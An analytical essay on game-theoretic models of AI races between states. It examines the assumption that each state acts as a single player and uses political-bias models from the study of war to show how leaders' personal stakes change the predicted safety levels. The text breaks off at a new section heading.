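# The unitary-actor assumption in models of AI races between states

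## The single-actor assumption and the race models built on it

The unitary-actor assumption treats a state as one player with one consistent set of preferences, usually the national interest. Everyday phrases such as "China decides" and "the US decides" rely on it, as do most formal models of how countries compete over artificial intelligence (AI). In practice, many different government bodies and company leaders make the decisions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organization RAND, mentions an AI action plan from the White House, export controls from the Commerce Department, and a push by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin for 60-hour weeks on the company's AI team. In China, the cabinet, called the State Council, issued an AI development plan in 2017. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel,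 Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadmap toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu.

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which rivals compete to build or deploy a technology first and can go faster by taking less care. Taking less care raises the chance of a disaster, such as loss of control of an AI system, that harms both rivals no matter who caused it. If each country is treated as a single rival, the model predicts how much risk the United States or China would accept in order to win. This leaves out the offices within each government, and it is unclear how much of the prediction would hold if they were included.

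### Two claims in one assumption

Political scientists have long compared real states with a single rational state. James Fearon's *Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations* (1998) compares two definitions of a domestic explanation of foreign policy. Under one, domestic politics matters when dealings inside a country lead it to a worse policy than a unitary, rational state would have chosen in the same position. This definition uses the unitary state as a benchmark even where it doesn't describe real states accurately.

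The assumption combines two claims, that a single actor sets national policy and that this actor gains what the country gains from winning and suffers what the country suffers in a disaster. Either claim can fail without the other. A dictator may set AI policy alone and still care mostly about staying in power, a mismatch between private and national stakes known as political bias. Conversely, a president, a general and a spy chief could all want what is best for the country and still produce a policy that none of them would have picked, because each controls a different part of it. Graham Allison's critique of the single-actor view, based on the Cuban missile crisis, concerns this kind of failure. Race models rely on both claims, so when a prediction fails it is hard to tell which claim was wrong.

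### How much safety a lead buys

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, roughly how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and the winner's safety level is the probability that the project avoids disaster.

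A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* stands for enmity, which measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster. At *e* = 0 losing is as good as winning, and at *e* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The frontrunner leads by some amount and has chosen safety level *s*. To overtake it, the laggard has to drop its own safety just below *s* − lead. Winning that way is worth about *s* − lead to the laggard, since success is worth 1 and comes with that probability. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the frontrunner avoids disaster with probability *s* and the laggard values a rival's success at 1 − *e*. So the laggard undercuts only if

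*s* − lead > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > lead/*e*.

The frontrunner can therefore maintain a safety level of at most lead/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for teams with full information.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.4. The frontrunner's safety level is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, which leaves a 25 percent risk of disaster. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety level to 0.45, and winning at that level is worth 0.45 to it. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the frontrunner had chosen a safety level of 0.8, the laggard would have cut its own to 0.5 and overtaken, because winning would be worth 0.5 to it and losing only 0.48.

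Safety choices of 0.75 for the frontrunner and 0.45 for the laggard, with the tie in scores going to the frontrunner, are a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing only its own choice. There are other equilibria with lower safety, in which the laggard chooses a safety level so low that it would rather lose than win at that level. The formula gives the safest equilibrium.

The frontrunner's 0.75 is also its state-level optimum, meaning the safety level that is best for the country as a whole given what the rival does. A higher level would lose the race, and a lower one would add risk without any benefit. The unitary-actor assumption makes the predicted choice and the state-level optimum identical by construction. Both countries would do better if they could commit to full safety. The frontrunner would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.6 instead of 0.75 and 0.45.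 The entire 25 percent risk comes from competition, since the players make no mistakes and act in their countries' interests.

The result is sensitive to both inputs. Doubling enmity to 0.8 with the same lead lowers safety to 0.375, a disaster risk of 62.5 percent. Cutting the lead to 0.1 with enmity at 0.4 raises the risk to 75 percent. With enmity at 0.3 or below, a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but only the laggard's *e* affects the result in the derivation above. How much the laggard minds losing determines how careful the frontrunner can be, so a change in who decides inside the laggard can alter the frontrunner's safety level without any change in the frontrunner's own government.

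Unexpectedly, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. Take two teams with enmity 0.5 and capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 0.4. Under the model's formulas, the chance of disaster is 60 percent if no team knows any capability, including its own, 73 percent if every team knows all capabilities, and 82 percent if each team knows only its own. Teams that know they are weak take larger risks, and when all capabilities are public, a close second forces the leader to take more risk too. The ranking of the last two cases reverses when capability can vary more widely. Having five fully informed teams instead of two raises the chance of disaster from 73 to 87 percent.

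That last figure bears on the choice of player. Five laboratories in two countries count as two players if governments set their safety levels, and as five if each laboratory sets its own. The mathematics works for either choice. Armstrong and colleagues refer to the players as teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the same payoffs and the same lead/*e* formula to companies. Abraham and colleagues, summarizing the original paper, describe its subject as countries' choices of safety precautions.

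Bova and colleagues' use of the formula also shows how much the result depends on what the players stand to receive. They propose that companies pledge part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If the companies pledge half, to causes they value as much as their own success, effective enmity falls by half. In the case above, it would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and a lead of 0.3 would then support full safety, even though the pledge changes only the stakes of the people choosing and not anyone's technology.

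### Waiting, catching up and safer technology

In a single-round model, states cannot wait until the technology is better understood. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds that option. Two states play over many periods, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the start of every period, each state chooses whether to deploy the technology. If it deploys, it can use either the most capable version its knowledge allows or a weaker one that it understands better. At the end of every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

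Deploying at the limit of one's knowledge ("full" deployment) carries a higher risk of disaster than deploying one level below it ("partial" deployment). An attempt can also fail without causing a disaster, and the game then continues. If the two states deploy different versions in the same period, the state with the more capable version tries first. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk, which is the reason to wait.

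The winner gets 0, the loser −*e*, and both get −1 in a disaster. These are the earlier payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so *e* means the same thing as before. Stafford and colleagues keep *e* below 1, so disaster is always worse than defeat. Since the game can have several equilibria, they report the one with the lowest risk of disaster, which makes their results best cases.

Making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3, partial deployment carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, and one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. If full deployment carries a risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy fully at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back. Above 20 percent, there is an even safer equilibrium in which the leader also holds back, and both states deploy only partial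 versions if they draw level.

The example's other values are a 25 percent chance per period of gaining a level, and fizzle rates of 50 percent for the level-1 version and 5 percent for the level-2 version. With these values, when full deployment carries a 21 percent risk, the race has about a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster. Lowering the risk of full deployment to 16 percent raises the chance of disaster over the whole race to about 17 percent, because both sides now find the most powerful version worth using. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Further safety improvements do reduce the danger, since the states are already deploying fully and cannot become less cautious. But in this example the overall risk never falls back to 4 percent. It is still about 5 percent when full deployment has become nearly as safe as partial deployment.

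With enmity at 0.6 the pattern is similar, but full deployment has to be riskier before anyone holds back. Safety research is therefore more likely to help between bitter rivals, because they would deploy fully even without it.

The second surprise is that a close race can be safer than one with a leader and a laggard, whereas in the one-round model a bigger lead always means more safety. In another of the paper's examples, a laggard at level 1 can get level-1 performance only through full deployment, at the limit of its knowledge, which carries an 11 percent risk. If it catches up to level 2, it can get the same performance through partial deployment, with a 1 percent risk.

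Whether the laggard risks deploying before it catches up depends on enmity and the chance that the crude version works. When both are high, the laggard deploys at once, and catching up makes the race safer. When either is low, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous because both sides then start deploying. At very low enmity, nobody deploys until the technology is fully mastered. Stafford and colleagues find both surprising results again when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when there are more than two players. They caution against concluding that outsiders should help laggards catch up, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never makes the race safer in their model.

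The players are states, but the paper justifies their payoffs, in which disaster is worse than defeat, by considering what the leaders of two rival states might prefer. One of its historical examples also doesn't fit a model that treats a state as a single player. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they could not reach him. He knew this raised the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war. This is a good example of trading safety for capability, but the added danger existed only because the president and the commanders were different people.

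### When restraint is stable

In the RAND model, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can stand in for human thinking at most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for catastrophic risk.

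| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | Both: 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | Country 1: *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*; Country 2: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | Country 1: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*; Country 2: *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | Both: 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, the cost *c* is coming anyway, and it always pays to accelerate too. The interesting case is a rival that stays on the baseline path. Accelerating then improves a country's odds of being first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and brings on the cost *c*. So racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if

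(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would be better off if neither did. If the inequality is reversed, the result is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

Let *x* = 0.3, *A* − *B* = 10 and *c* = 3. The left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 3, so this is a coordination game. If *A* = 12 and *B* = 2, mutual restraint gives each country 7 and mutual racing gives each 4. A country that races alone gets 6 and leaves the other with 2. Neither country wants to race first, but each will race if it expects the other to. If *c* falls to 1, a country that races alone gets 8, more than the 7 it gets from mutual restraint, so restraint breaks down.

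Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries collect smaller returns from ordinary AI progress until it does. Restraint can then survive even where the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* still at 1 and a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in a given round, mutual restraint is stable if its interim returns are at least about 0.11 per round higher than a lone accelerator's. This assumes that each country sticks to one path throughout. The longer AGI is likely to take, the smaller the difference needs to be.

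The RAND report explicitly leaves aside companies' tactics and assumes that companies follow the priorities their governments set. That is a strong assumption for a report that opens with technology companies racing each other and describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. It lists private firms among the actors that a larger version of the model should add. But adding players would relax only the first of the two claims in the unitary-actor assumption. It would still leave open what *A*, *B* and *c* are worth to the official who signs the order.

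In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma, from general assumptions about states. They model states as rational agents that put survival first, which can make a terrible gamble look sensible. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligent system and a 20 percent chance that China builds one if it does not. If subjugation is as bad as extinction (an enmity of 1 in the terms used here), the United States builds the system. They argue that a race would also risk war and political breakdown at home, and that these added risks are large enough for both states to prefer mutual restraint.

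The domestic part of that argument fits poorly with the model. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled such a system, perhaps one company or one part of the security establishment, would gain decisive power over the rest of the country and could more easily carry out a coup. They count this as a harm to the state, which it surely is, but it might be the main attraction for the people who would hold the power. The payoff table cannot represent this difference because it treats the state as a single player.

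The models disagree more sharply over whether the size of the disaster deters anyone. In the RAND model, a large enough *c* makes restraint stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two "risk-neutral sovereign agents", each weighing whether to deploy first or let the rival do so. Each side's loss from a disaster is the same whoever deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. Suppose deployment costs 1, goes well with probability 0.8 and leaves nothing for the second mover. Leading then beats following whenever the technology is worth more than 1.25, however large the disaster. But deployment is worth its risks only above 3.75 if each side would lose 10 in a disaster, and only above 6.25 if each would lose 20. Between 1.25 and the higher threshold, both players rush to deploy even though the expected value is negative.

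The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on what happens if a state doesn't deploy. Tan assumes that a rival will deploy just as dangerously, so holding back never prevents a disaster. In the RAND model, the extra cost doesn't arise if both states hold back. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND game describes the choice before a race begins and the preemption game describes a race already under way. That seems fair, but it means the cancellation result cannot show that a race will start, or that two states could not agree to stop one. The paper also cites AI companies that closed safety teams, including OpenAI in 2024, as evidence that the United States and China are economizing on safety. These company decisions are evidence about national policy only if the company and the country are the same player.

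### Room for a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven, ask whether a pause on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a pause. In their game, each of two states either pauses or races. Pausing is perfectly safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a disaster is worth −*C*.

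The game falls into one of four "worlds", depending on the size of the lead and of *C*. In the first, both states pause, and in the second, both race. In the third, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the RAND coordination game. In the fourth, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) and low uncertainty about what building a superintelligence requires (0.1 on the paper's scale), the paper's formulas put the boundaries at *C* values of about 1.59 and 8.86. Below the lower boundary, both states race. Between the two, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above the upper boundary, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. More uncertainty makes pausing easier. At 0.2, the boundaries fall to about 0.76 and 2.16.

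With a lead of 0.3 and the original uncertainty, the frontrunner pauses even at *C* = 0, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races unless *C* exceeds about 3.9, because racing against a paused frontrunner raises its chance of winning from about 5 percent to 18 percent. The frustrated laggard thus reappears in a model that works quite differently.

Roussel and colleagues present their model as an advance on Armstrong's because it lets a disaster be worse than losing by any margin. The difference is partly a matter of scale. In their payoffs the drop from winning to losing is *W* and the drop from winning to disaster is 1 + *C*, so enmity in the earlier sense is *W*/(1 + *C*). A mutual pause between equals becomes stable when enmity falls to about 0.39, and at about 0.10 pausing is best whatever the rival does. Armstrong's model covers those values too. The newer model adds an all-or-nothing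 choice between pausing and racing, which allows two stable outcomes that differ only in whether the states trust each other.

A great deal therefore depends on the size of *C*, and Roussel and colleagues accept that the players' beliefs about its size are what count. They argue that players increasingly believe it is large, citing evidence that includes an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, the 28-country Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence suggests that concern has spread. But the people who sign letters, answer polls and run safety institutes do not set the pace of AI development, and the model allows each country only one belief about *C*.

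The paper comes close to this point in its list of limitations, under the heading "nested games". It says that it treats nations as rational actors, whereas real policy results from the actions of many agents playing their own games inside each country. Its example is the American party in power, which wants to keep the presidency at an election held every four years and may therefore prefer short-term policies to those that would be rational for the nation in the long run.

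## When the decision-maker's stakes differ from the country's

A party that wants to keep the presidency may set the country's AI policy alone, but its stakes differ from the country's. The smallest change to a race model that reflects this is to keep one decision-maker per state and drop only the assumption that the decision-maker gains and loses what the country does. Modelers of AI races still tend to make this assumption. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race as a series of games between two actors, the United States and China. Scholars of war dropped the assumption years ago, and their results are a useful guide to what happens without it.

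### Political bias and the decision to go to war

The idea that a ruler's stakes in war can differ from the country's goes back at least to 1795, when Immanuel Kant complained that war does not require of a ruler "the least sacrifice of the pleasures of his table" (quoted in Davis, *War as a Redistributive Problem*). Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007) quantifies this difference.

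In their model, two countries know each other's wealth and chances of winning, and a war follows if either wants one. Fighting costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction *G* of the loser's. One pivotal person decides for each country, such as a monarch, a president or the median voter. This person has a share of the country's wealth at risk and would receive a share of the spoils. Political bias, *b*, is the share of the spoils divided by the share at risk. A ruler who owns 1 percent of the country and would receive 3 percent of the spoils has a bias of 3. Only the ratio matters, so a ruler who owns half the country and would receive half the spoils has a bias of 1, the same as an ordinary citizen.

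Jackson and Morelli include glory, power and a better chance of re-election in "spoils". Bias can also be below 1, for instance if a leader would lose office after a defeat and so gives the losses extra weight.

With a probability *p* of winning, the decision-maker wants war if

*b* × *p* × *G* × (rival's wealth) > [*C* + (1 − *p*)*G*] × (own wealth).

Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and even odds of winning a war. Fighting costs each country 10 percent of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. For a leader with bias *b*, the expected gain is 20*b* and the expected loss is 30, so the leader wants to fight only if *b* is above 1.5.

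Unbiased leaders sometimes want war too. If the rival has wealth of 200 and the odds are still even, an unbiased leader of the poorer country expects to gain 40 from war and lose 30, so the country would accept any payment above 10 to stay at peace. The richer country expects a war to leave it 40 worse off, so it would pay up to 40 to avoid one. The gap of 30 is the wealth that fighting would destroy, 10 percent of the combined 300. Spoils only move wealth from one country to the other, so avoiding war saves the two sides 30 in total, which they can share. Jackson and Morelli prove the general result that at most one of two unbiased countries wants war, and the other can always afford to buy it off if agreements are enforceable. They offer this "unbiased peace" as a reason why democracies rarely fight each other, on the assumption that democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

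The cancellation fails when a leader is biased, because a biased leader counts a unit of spoils as more than a unit of loss. In the example with two equal countries, an unbiased leader would pay at most 10 to avoid a war. A rival leader with a bias of 3 would settle for exactly 10, so a bargain is just possible. A rival with a bias of 4 would demand 12.5, and the two countries fight even though both know the odds and could sign a binding treaty. If both leaders have a bias of 2, each would rather fight than keep the peace, so neither has any reason to pay. In the example with the richer rival, though, a deal always exists, because the poorer country's leader never demands as much as 40, no matter how biased.

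The result also holds only if agreements are enforceable. Otherwise, a country can take the payment, which makes it richer and perhaps stronger, and attack anyway. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 10 would secure peace under a binding treaty. Without one, the recipient attacks, because the payment raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. A payment of 8 keeps the peace even without a treaty, because it hardly changes the odds. In an earlier draft, Jackson and Morelli cite the Munich Agreement of 1938 as a famous case of appeasement that failed for lack of commitment. Concessions in an AI race could fail for the same reason if they took the form of chips or technical knowledge, which would help the recipient compete.

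Davis accepts that stakes within a country are unequal but argues that this is not enough to explain a war. In his model, one domestic group receives the proceeds of war, another receives the proceeds of peace, and the government cares more about the first. If the government can move money between the groups for free, it always chooses peace, even if it gives the first group a thousand times the weight of the second. Peace leaves more to divide, so the government can compensate the first group for what it would have received from war.

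War becomes possible when some of the money transferred between groups within the country is lost. Suppose a war is equally likely to leave the country with 110 or 90, minus a cost of 2, while a peaceful deal would leave it with 102. If the government gives the group that benefits from war three times the weight of the other group, Davis's formula predicts war when more than about 9 percent of any transfer is lost, and peace otherwise.

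If losing an AI race would ruin a leader, the country could promise compensation for holding back. This possibility is a serious objection to any argument that goes straight from a leader's private stakes to national recklessness. However, the leader would have to collect after losing, when nobody at home would have much reason to pay. Davis recognizes this as a separate commitment problem between leaders and the people who keep them in office.

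### Personal stakes in the safety race

Neither Jackson and Morelli nor Davis writes about AI. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity between teams as a possible refinement but do not develop it. The calculations below combine the two lines of work as an illustration and are not published results.

Let *W*, *L* and *D* be what the person deciding for the laggard personally gets from winning, from losing safely and from a disaster. As before, overtaking a frontrunner with safety level *s* means winning at about *s* − lead, so the laggard's decision-maker overtakes if

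(*s* − lead)(*W* − *D*) > *s*(*L* − *D*).

Dividing by *W* − *D* gives the same condition as before, *s* > lead/*e*, with

*e* = (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*).

This is the decision-maker's personal enmity. If the nation's payoffs are 100, 60 and 0, its enmity is 40/100 = 0.4, as in the earlier example. In the table, the lead stays at 0.3 and only the lagging state's decision-maker changes.

| Laggard's decision-maker | Payoffs from win, loss, disaster | Personal enmity | Political bias | Frontrunner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
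|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the nation's stakes | 100, 60, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Faces ruin after losing | 100, 10, 0 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Has shelter from disaster | 100, 60, 50 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Takes the blame for disaster but not for losing | 100, 90, 0 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0% |

The frontrunner's safety level falls from 0.75 to 0.33 when a leader who faces ruin makes the rival state's decisions. If the rival's decision-maker would be blamed for a disaster but not for coming second, the frontrunner can choose complete safety.

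A leader who would be ruined by losing the race and a leader who is sheltered from disaster both have reason to take more risk than their country would want. The first would suffer fully from a disaster but finds losing nearly as bad. The second minds losing no more than the country does but would come through a disaster fairly well. Making leaders share the consequences of an accident would help with the second leader but not the first, who already shares them and would take less risk if defeat were less damaging to them personally.

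The bias column applies Jackson and Morelli's ratio to the race. For the nation, overtaking would turn a loss into a win, a gain of 40, at the risk of turning a safe loss into a disaster, a drop of 60. A leader with shelter gets the full gain but bears only 10 of the drop, so the bias is 6. With these national payoffs and this lead, the frontrunner's safety level is 0.3 + 0.45/*b*, up to a maximum of 1, where *b* is the bias of the laggard's leader. Even a moderate bias can make the race much more dangerous, because safety falls fastest when *b* is low. Raising *b* from 1 to 2 lowers safety from 0.75 to 0.525, while raising it from 6 to 13.5 lowers safety by only about 0.04.

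In this model, it hardly matters who decides for the frontrunner, because anyone who prefers a safe win to a disaster will choose the highest safety level that still lets the frontrunner win. This strange prediction depends on the frontrunner knowing both its lead and the personal stakes of its rival's leader.

Suppose the frontrunner believes that the laggard's leader has an enmity of 0.4 when the true figure is 0.9. The frontrunner chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the laggard wins with a level just under 0.45. The risk of disaster is then about 55 percent. If the frontrunner had known the true figure, it would have won the race, but the risk would have been 67 percent.

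Some leaders may fall outside the range these models cover. Armstrong and colleagues leave enmity above 1 out of their analysis. Stafford and colleagues call *e* < 1 an important scope condition, and give the example of two leaders who prefer a rival's global dominance to nuclear annihilation. A leader who expects prison or death after a defeat might not share that preference. For example, payoffs of 100 for winning, −20 for losing and 0 for a disaster give an enmity of 1.2. Bearing only a small share of a disaster's harm isn't enough to push a leader's enmity above 1, because the leader has to prefer the disaster to defeat.

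In the one-round race, going above 1 makes no further difference. A laggard that takes no precautions still cannot overtake a frontrunner whose safety level equals its lead, so safety stays at 0.3 and the risk at 70 percent. Going above 1 could matter more in Stafford and colleagues' game, where states can wait until they understand the technology better. A laggard has reason to wait largely because it fears disaster, and a national leader who would rather have the disaster than lose doesn't have that reason.

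Personal enmity also matters in the game when it is below 1. Whether the race becomes safer or more dangerous when the laggard catches up depends partly on the laggard's enmity, so a new political leader in the lagging country could reverse the effect of the same technical progress.

### One biased leader in the RAND game

In the RAND game, a lead doesn't protect anyone, and bias on either side can start a race. With the earlier numbers (*x* = 0.3, *A* = 12, *B* = 2 and *c* = 3), racing against a restrained rival brought an extra benefit of 2 at a cost of 3, so mutual restraint was stable. If country 1's leader has a bias of 2, meaning that their share of the benefits is twice their share of the catastrophic cost, they weigh a benefit of 4 against a cost of 3 and prefer to race. Any bias above 1.5 would have the same effect.

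The table shows the personal payoffs of country 1's leader, scaled so that the full cost still counts as 3, and the national payoffs of country 2, whose leader is unbiased.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 (bias of 2): baseline** | 14; 7 | 7; 6 |
| **Country 1 (bias of 2): accelerated** | 15; 2 | 11; 4 |

Country 1's leader does better by accelerating whatever country 2 does. Country 2's leader would prefer to hold back if country 1 did, but knows that it won't, and so accelerates to get 4 instead of 2. Mutual racing is now the only equilibrium, even though only one leader is biased. An observer could not tell from the two countries' behavior which leader that is.

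Leader bias can destroy restraint more easily than it can create it, because a single leader biased toward racing can be enough to end it. If *c* is only 1, two unbiased states are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. An unusually cautious leader, with a bias below 0.5, would hold back as long as the rival did, but mutual restraint is stable only if both countries have such leaders.

Bias also changes what an agreement needs to include. Abraham and colleagues stress verification, which would let each country see that the other is holding back. That could be enough between unbiased leaders in a coordination game, since neither wants to race against a restrained rival. But the leader in the table would still prefer to race, getting 15 from racing against a restrained rival and 14 from holding back too. An agreement would also need a penalty for racing worth more than 1 to that leader personally.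 Sanctions that fell mostly on the population might not be enough.

The biased leader would still sign an agreement with such a penalty, because mutual restraint gives 14 and mutual racing gives 11. This is more hopeful than Jackson and Morelli's result, in which a strong enough bias can rule out even an enforceable deal. The results differ because in the RAND game each side has even odds of winning whether both race or both hold back, so for a biased leader a mutual race only adds risk. If country 1 had a 70 percent chance of winning an all-out race, perhaps because it had more computing power, its leader would refuse to sign if their bias were above 1.5. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs among the extensions their model needs, including a country that can push the risks of unsafe AI onto others. A leader who can push those risks onto the rest of the population creates much the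 same problem.

### Evidence from votes on the draft

All of this assumes that personal stakes affect national decisions. That is hard to test, because a politician who stands to profit from a war may also believe in it. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) provides an unusually clean test, using votes on conscription in the US Congress during the two world wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War. It compares members who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age, who were not subject to the draft. In Tufts Now's *How Personal Interest Sways Politicians’ Votes* (2024), McGuirk likens the design to a clinical trial, because the sex of a given child is as good as random.

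McGuirk and colleagues identified 248 roll-call votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974 and could classify 140 of them as clearly for or against. Their main sample has 2,287 legislators and 26,373 individual votes. Legislators took the pro-conscription side 58 percent of the time. Having a draft-age son lowered that share by 7 to 11 percentage points compared with having a draft-age daughter.

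The proposed age limits often changed between votes, so a legislator's son could be inside the limits on one vote and outside them on another. Comparing each legislator's votes across these two situations removes any fixed difference in ideology, and it gave almost the same effect, 6 to 11 points. At the upper age limit, legislators whose sons were just too old for the draft were 18.8 points more likely to support it than those whose sons were just young enough. The same comparison for legislators with an only daughter showed no significant effect.

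Legislators were 12.7 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription one year after a son passed the draft age limit than one year before. This is hard to explain if having a draft-age son simply teaches a legislator what conscription does to families, because that knowledge should last after the son is too old to serve. Having a draft-age son also made no difference to how often legislators sided with known hawks on votes unrelated to the draft.

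The personal risk behind these votes was fairly small. In an earlier version of their paper, McGuirk and colleagues estimate that about 15 percent of registered men were drafted over the four wars and that a registrant had roughly a 0.2 percent chance of dying in battle. The same version describes a 1917 amendment that would have made members of Congress themselves subject to the draft. One supporter said it would be shameful to "send young boys to do the fighting, while our precious hides are exempt". The House defeated the amendment by 130 votes to 86.

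The study is good evidence that legislators' personal stakes change their votes on national security. It doesn't give a value of *b* for a president, who faces different pressures from one legislator among hundreds, and it concerns the means of fighting a war more than the decision to start one. It also doesn't show that legislators with more at stake made better choices for the country. McGuirk and colleagues find that during the First World War, conscription was relatively popular and legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. Their personal stakes seem to have moved their votes away from what voters wanted.

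The comparison with AI also gets weaker as the disaster gets worse. Congress could exempt its own members from the draft, and a leader might escape the worst of an AI accident that wrecked a power grid or a banking system, but holding office would not protect anyone from a disaster that killed everybody. For risks of that size, the sheltered leader in the table above is no longer a relevant case. The leader who faces ruin after losing still is, because the danger in that case comes from how bad defeat is.

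### Choosing a biased leader on purpose

Bias need not be a failure of representation, because citizens might want a leader who is keener on war than they are and can therefore demand more from a rival. Jackson and Morelli show this with the two countries with wealth of 100, where an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 for peace. Each country can choose a leader with a bias of either 1 (unbiased) or 3. If both choose 1, there is no war and no payment. If only one chooses 3, that country collects 10 and there is still no war. If both choose 3, they fight. The stable outcome is for one country to have a biased leader and the other an unbiased one.

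They show that some equilibrium without war always exists, and that in any such equilibrium at least one country has a leader with a bias above 1. If so, a hawkish leader is not in itself evidence that a state has stopped acting in the national interest. The state can still be modeled as a single rational actor, but one that chooses its leader rather than its policy. This defense of the unitary-actor assumption works better for states whose citizens choose their leaders than for dictatorships, where nobody may have chosen the ruler's bias with the country's interests in mind.

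It is also risky, because a country usually has to choose its leader before it knows what disputes will arise. In another example, the winner of a war takes either 40 or 60 percent of the loser's wealth, and nobody knows which when the leaders are chosen. A leader with a bias of 3 collects 10 if the share is 40 percent but starts a war if it is 60. A leader with a bias of 2 avoids war in both cases but collects only 5 if the share is 40 percent. If the 40 percent share has a 90 percent chance, the country that chooses first does best, on average, with the more biased leader, despite the 10 percent chance of war. Jackson and Morelli conclude that enforceable treaties may indirectly cause some wars, by giving countries a reason to choose leaders who can exploit the treaties.

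The same temptation could arise in an AI race if states compensated each other for slowing down. A government that expected concessions on trade or chips in return for restraint would have a reason to put someone in charge who seemed eager to race.

Without such payments, Jackson and Morelli find that citizens always do best with an unbiased leader. The result is different for the laggard in the safety race, because the frontrunner adjusts its precautions to the person it faces. With the earlier lead of 0.3 and a lagging nation whose own enmity is 0.4, an unbiased leader gives that nation an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Under the leader who faces ruin after losing, the payoff falls to 0.2, since the nation still loses the race and the winner is far less careful. Under the leader who hardly minds losing, it rises to 0.6, because the frontrunner can take every precaution. So a lagging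 country that can't bargain over the race would do best to hand the decision to someone less competitive than its own citizens.

Domestic politics may well discourage choosing a dove, since a candidate who is relaxed about coming second is hard to get elected. Choosing a hawk to bargain or a dove to calm the frontrunner only works if the rival can see who decides and believes that nobody at home will overrule that person.

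## Leaders who fear losing office

In the earlier table, the risk of disaster more than doubled for the leader who "faces ruin after losing", but that ruin was assumed. Most leaders stand to lose their jobs, and fear of that can change how much risk they accept. A leader who expects to fall soon has little left to lose from a gamble that fails, and one who will be out of office in a few years may ignore dangers that come later. But voters can also make a leader too careful.

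### Gambling for resurrection

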